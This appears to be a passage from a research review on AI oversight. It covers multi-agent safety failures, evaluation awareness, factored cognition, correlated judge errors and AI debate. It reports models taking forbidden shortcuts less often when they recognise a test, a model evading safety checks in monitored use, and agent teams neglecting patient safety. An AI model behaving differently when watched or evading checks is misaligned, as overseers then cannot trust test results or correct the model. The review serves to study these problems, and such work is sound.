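| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. Testing a single agent therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave, and neither does testing a team on a different task.

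Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap. In the news task they account for 16%, which was not statistically significant. The 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them at random.

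Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole program's safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task either. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought teams up to the level of single agents in the sepsis task and, for all but one of the models, to within a few points of that level in the news task.

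In these teams, making one agent responsible worked better than making everyone responsible. This supports Churchman's view that somebody needs an idea of the whole, but counts against his later hope that a system could be under control without any one part being the controller.

The study's measure is debatable because the agents had two conflicting goals. A team that misses more sepsis cases usually spends less, and a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score. Since a missed case was fatal, the single agents' choices are easier to defend. But the experiment shows only that dividing the work changed how the model balanced the two goals, not that teams are careless in general. All five models also came from one company, Anthropic.

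### When each person has a separate agent

In those experiments, the members of a team all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that served different people but had to share something. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget, programmers' agents shared a queue for adding changes to software before a deadline, and patients' agents shared a clinic's calendar. In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In each of the 77 scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team with one agent per person to a single coordinator that served everyone.

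| What the agents shared | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (value of finished work, as a share of the best possible) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue (value of changes added, as a share of the best possible) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

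In the fourth setting, one person in each group made a particular request, such as asking for only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons in different settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only about half to two thirds of cases. But at the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message one another (81.0% against 69.5%), because they could still read shared notes about the patients.

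The remedies that worked also depended on the setting. A lead agent greatly improved the use of the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control of group orders was no better than running the failed attempts again. For group orders, software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages worked better. With it, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the attempts that had failed, compared with 46% when they tried again without it. At the clinic, three extra instructions, such as not to end a call before booking the patient, raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, well above the coordinator. These remedies might work less well on new problems, because the researchers designed them after studying the failures.

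A coordinator sees everybody's requests in one place, which is an advantage unrelated to teamwork. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because lacking a shared view is part of using separate agents. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain if every agent had the same information.

Agents can also do badly together because they are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning about a road tended to react in the same way, which made the group's journeys longer. People's reactions varied more, which may have kept both roads in use. Avoiding a road after a warning is a reasonable choice for one driver, so testing one agent wouldn't reveal the problem, just as inspecting one bank wouldn't show that it owned the same assets as another.

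### Models that can tell a test from real use

Isolation may also distort the evidence about a single model. Testing a model by itself requires inventing a situation for it, and models have become good at recognising invented situations, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about which kind each was. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Models may also make the distinction without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier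 could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of the six models it covered.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 30% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, the testers will see shortcuts in

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

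of tests, when the rate in real use is 30%. Running ten times as many tests would only give them a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the general point that a record of good behaviour in tests is consistent with many different ways of behaving elsewhere, unless people can assume that the model acts alike in both.

Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit. Awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects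 that Anthropic gave little indication of how large these influences were, or whether they made the model look better or worse. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice told it, in one added sentence, that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

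OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. Hsu and Arnesen think that models in tests often guess the purpose wrongly and act on the guess.

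These findings suggest that taking a narrower view of an AI system can make the evidence less objective. Blinding in medical trials keeps the assessors' knowledge from affecting the result, but in a test of an AI model, the model's inferences about the experiment can distort the result. Those inferences may be easier to make when the test is simpler and more artificial.

One remedy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, is to make tests out of real conversations by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced as many as nine messages, models' judgements still depended on which company's model had written the original conversation. Another remedy is to monitor real use. Anthropic did this inside the company and found Mythos 5.1 evading safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Monitoring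 avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds a failure only after it has happened.

### Dividing one question among many readers

Testers also need to judge whether an AI's answer is right, which becomes harder as answers get longer and more technical. One proposal is to divide the judgement into questions small enough for a person to answer one without seeing the rest. The research organisation Ought called this factored cognition. If a question is still too large, people can divide it again, which computer scientists call recursive decomposition.

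Suppose an AI has read a 300-page lease and says that a tenant can leave next March without a penalty. Nobody has time to read the whole lease, so 30 people read ten pages each. A coordinator divides the question:

1. Does the lease allow the tenant to leave early?
2. Is next March one of the permitted dates?
3. Has the tenant met the conditions?
   - Has the tenant paid all the rent?
   - Did the tenant give written notice six months in advance?

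If every answer is yes, the AI was right. The person checking the notice reads on page 240 that it must be in writing, finds an email the tenant sent last August, and answers yes. But page 12, which somebody else has, defines "in writing" to exclude email. The tenant can't leave, and the readers missed the AI's simple mistake even though they were all careful. A question about definitions would have caught it, but the coordinator would have needed to suspect that the definitions mattered.

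Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran into a similar difficulty in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a model to summarise sections of a book, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without having read the rest. Readers who knew the books gave the best model's summaries six out of seven only 5% of the time, while summaries by people averaged about six. The model's summaries contained many of the important events but often read like lists. Wu and colleagues pointed out that a detail early in a mystery novel may matter only much later, so someone who summarises the early chapters alone has no reason to keep it.

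The 5% is out of date because the model was far weaker than current ones, which can read a whole book at once. The problem with the mystery novel still applies, because it comes from dividing the book and would affect even a perfect summariser.

### Errors that add up and errors that coincide

Even a good division of a question needs very reliable answers. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

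0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37.

Checkers can improve this a great deal. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors, corrects the rest and never spoils a correct step.

| Checkers for each step | Errors left per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| One | 0.1% | 90% |
| Two who make independent mistakes | 0.01% | 99% |
| Two who make the same mistakes | 0.1% | 90% |

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, they both miss the same error 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when their mistakes coincide completely. The FBI's fingerprint examiners made the same mistake as one another because they knew each other's conclusions. AI models might make the same mistakes without communicating, because developers train them on similar data in similar ways.

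Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure this, since two very accurate models will mostly agree by being right. On questions with two possible answers, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. If they actually agree on 91%, they have gone half of the way from 82% to complete agreement, a similarity of 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% if they were independent.

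Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a refined version of this measure that accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. They found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models became more capable. Similar mistakes are a serious problem for anyone who plans to have one AI check another, because the errors that matter most are the ones the checker shares. Using models from two companies may help, but somebody has to measure whether their errors differ.

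In mathematics, checking every piece can sometimes be enough. A proof checker such as Lean, which Hu and colleagues used for their error bound, tests each step of a proof by fixed rules and rejects a proof with a missing step. It makes errors so rarely that it can reliably check proofs with thousands of steps. But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove, and nobody knows how to write most questions, including the one about the lease, in a form it could check.

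### Letting two AIs argue

Checking every piece may also take too long. If a question is split into five, and each part is split into five twice more, there are 125 small questions to check. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is a way to check only one of them. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person or a weaker AI judges. In the version with recursive decomposition, the attacker chooses the claim it thinks is wrong at each level, so the judge has to settle only the last one. In the lease example, an attacker who had read everything would challenge the definition on page 12.

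The original paper tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple classifier that saw only six pixels, identified the right digit 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them. Later experiments used questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate helps in such experiments by bringing out evidence from the hidden story. These experiments are therefore better evidence that debate can help a judge who lacks a crucial fact than that it can help one who couldn't follow the argument even with that fact.

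*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a harder test, which used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. In experiments with 507 people, debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, but weaker AI models did not improve as judges. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value given for that increase is 1.0, so it is not evidence of a real effect. Even after the debates, people were wrong about four times in ten, which is far too often to rely on a long chain of such judgements.

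### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Debate relies on the attacker being able to find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how this can fail when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it contains a mistake but neither side can say which step is wrong.

Her example was about prime numbers. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can do the same for a 600-digit number in a moment. But if that number is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

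Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one claim is false. The honest debater knows this from the remainder but can't tell which one it is. If it has to choose a claim to attack and picks at random, it will be wrong 99% of the time. The judge can't simply accept the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a sound argument. (In this case the judge could calculate the remainder too, but most subjects have no such shortcut.)

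In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI, the prover, divides the question into smaller claims. The attacker, called the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to identify a false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. With the 100 ranges, the estimator can give every claim a probability of 0.99. The prover can't profitably dispute these estimates, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. Together, the estimates imply that about one claim is false, so they don't support the conclusion that the number is prime.

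The protocol needs an assumption to protect honest provers. Suppose a prover has a sound argument with 100 steps, all of which must be true, and the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.99 instead of 1. If the judge treats the steps as independent, these small errors lower the probability of the conclusion from 1 to 0.37. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments for problems with "sufficiently stable decompositions", which roughly means that small errors about the pieces don't make a large difference to the conclusion.

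An argument can be stable in this sense if it has some redundancy. If a conclusion holds whenever at least 51 of 100 independent pieces of evidence are right, lowering the probability that each piece is right from 1 to 0.99 has almost no effect on the probability that the conclusion holds. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that still holds despite small mistakes, and some true claims may not have such an argument.
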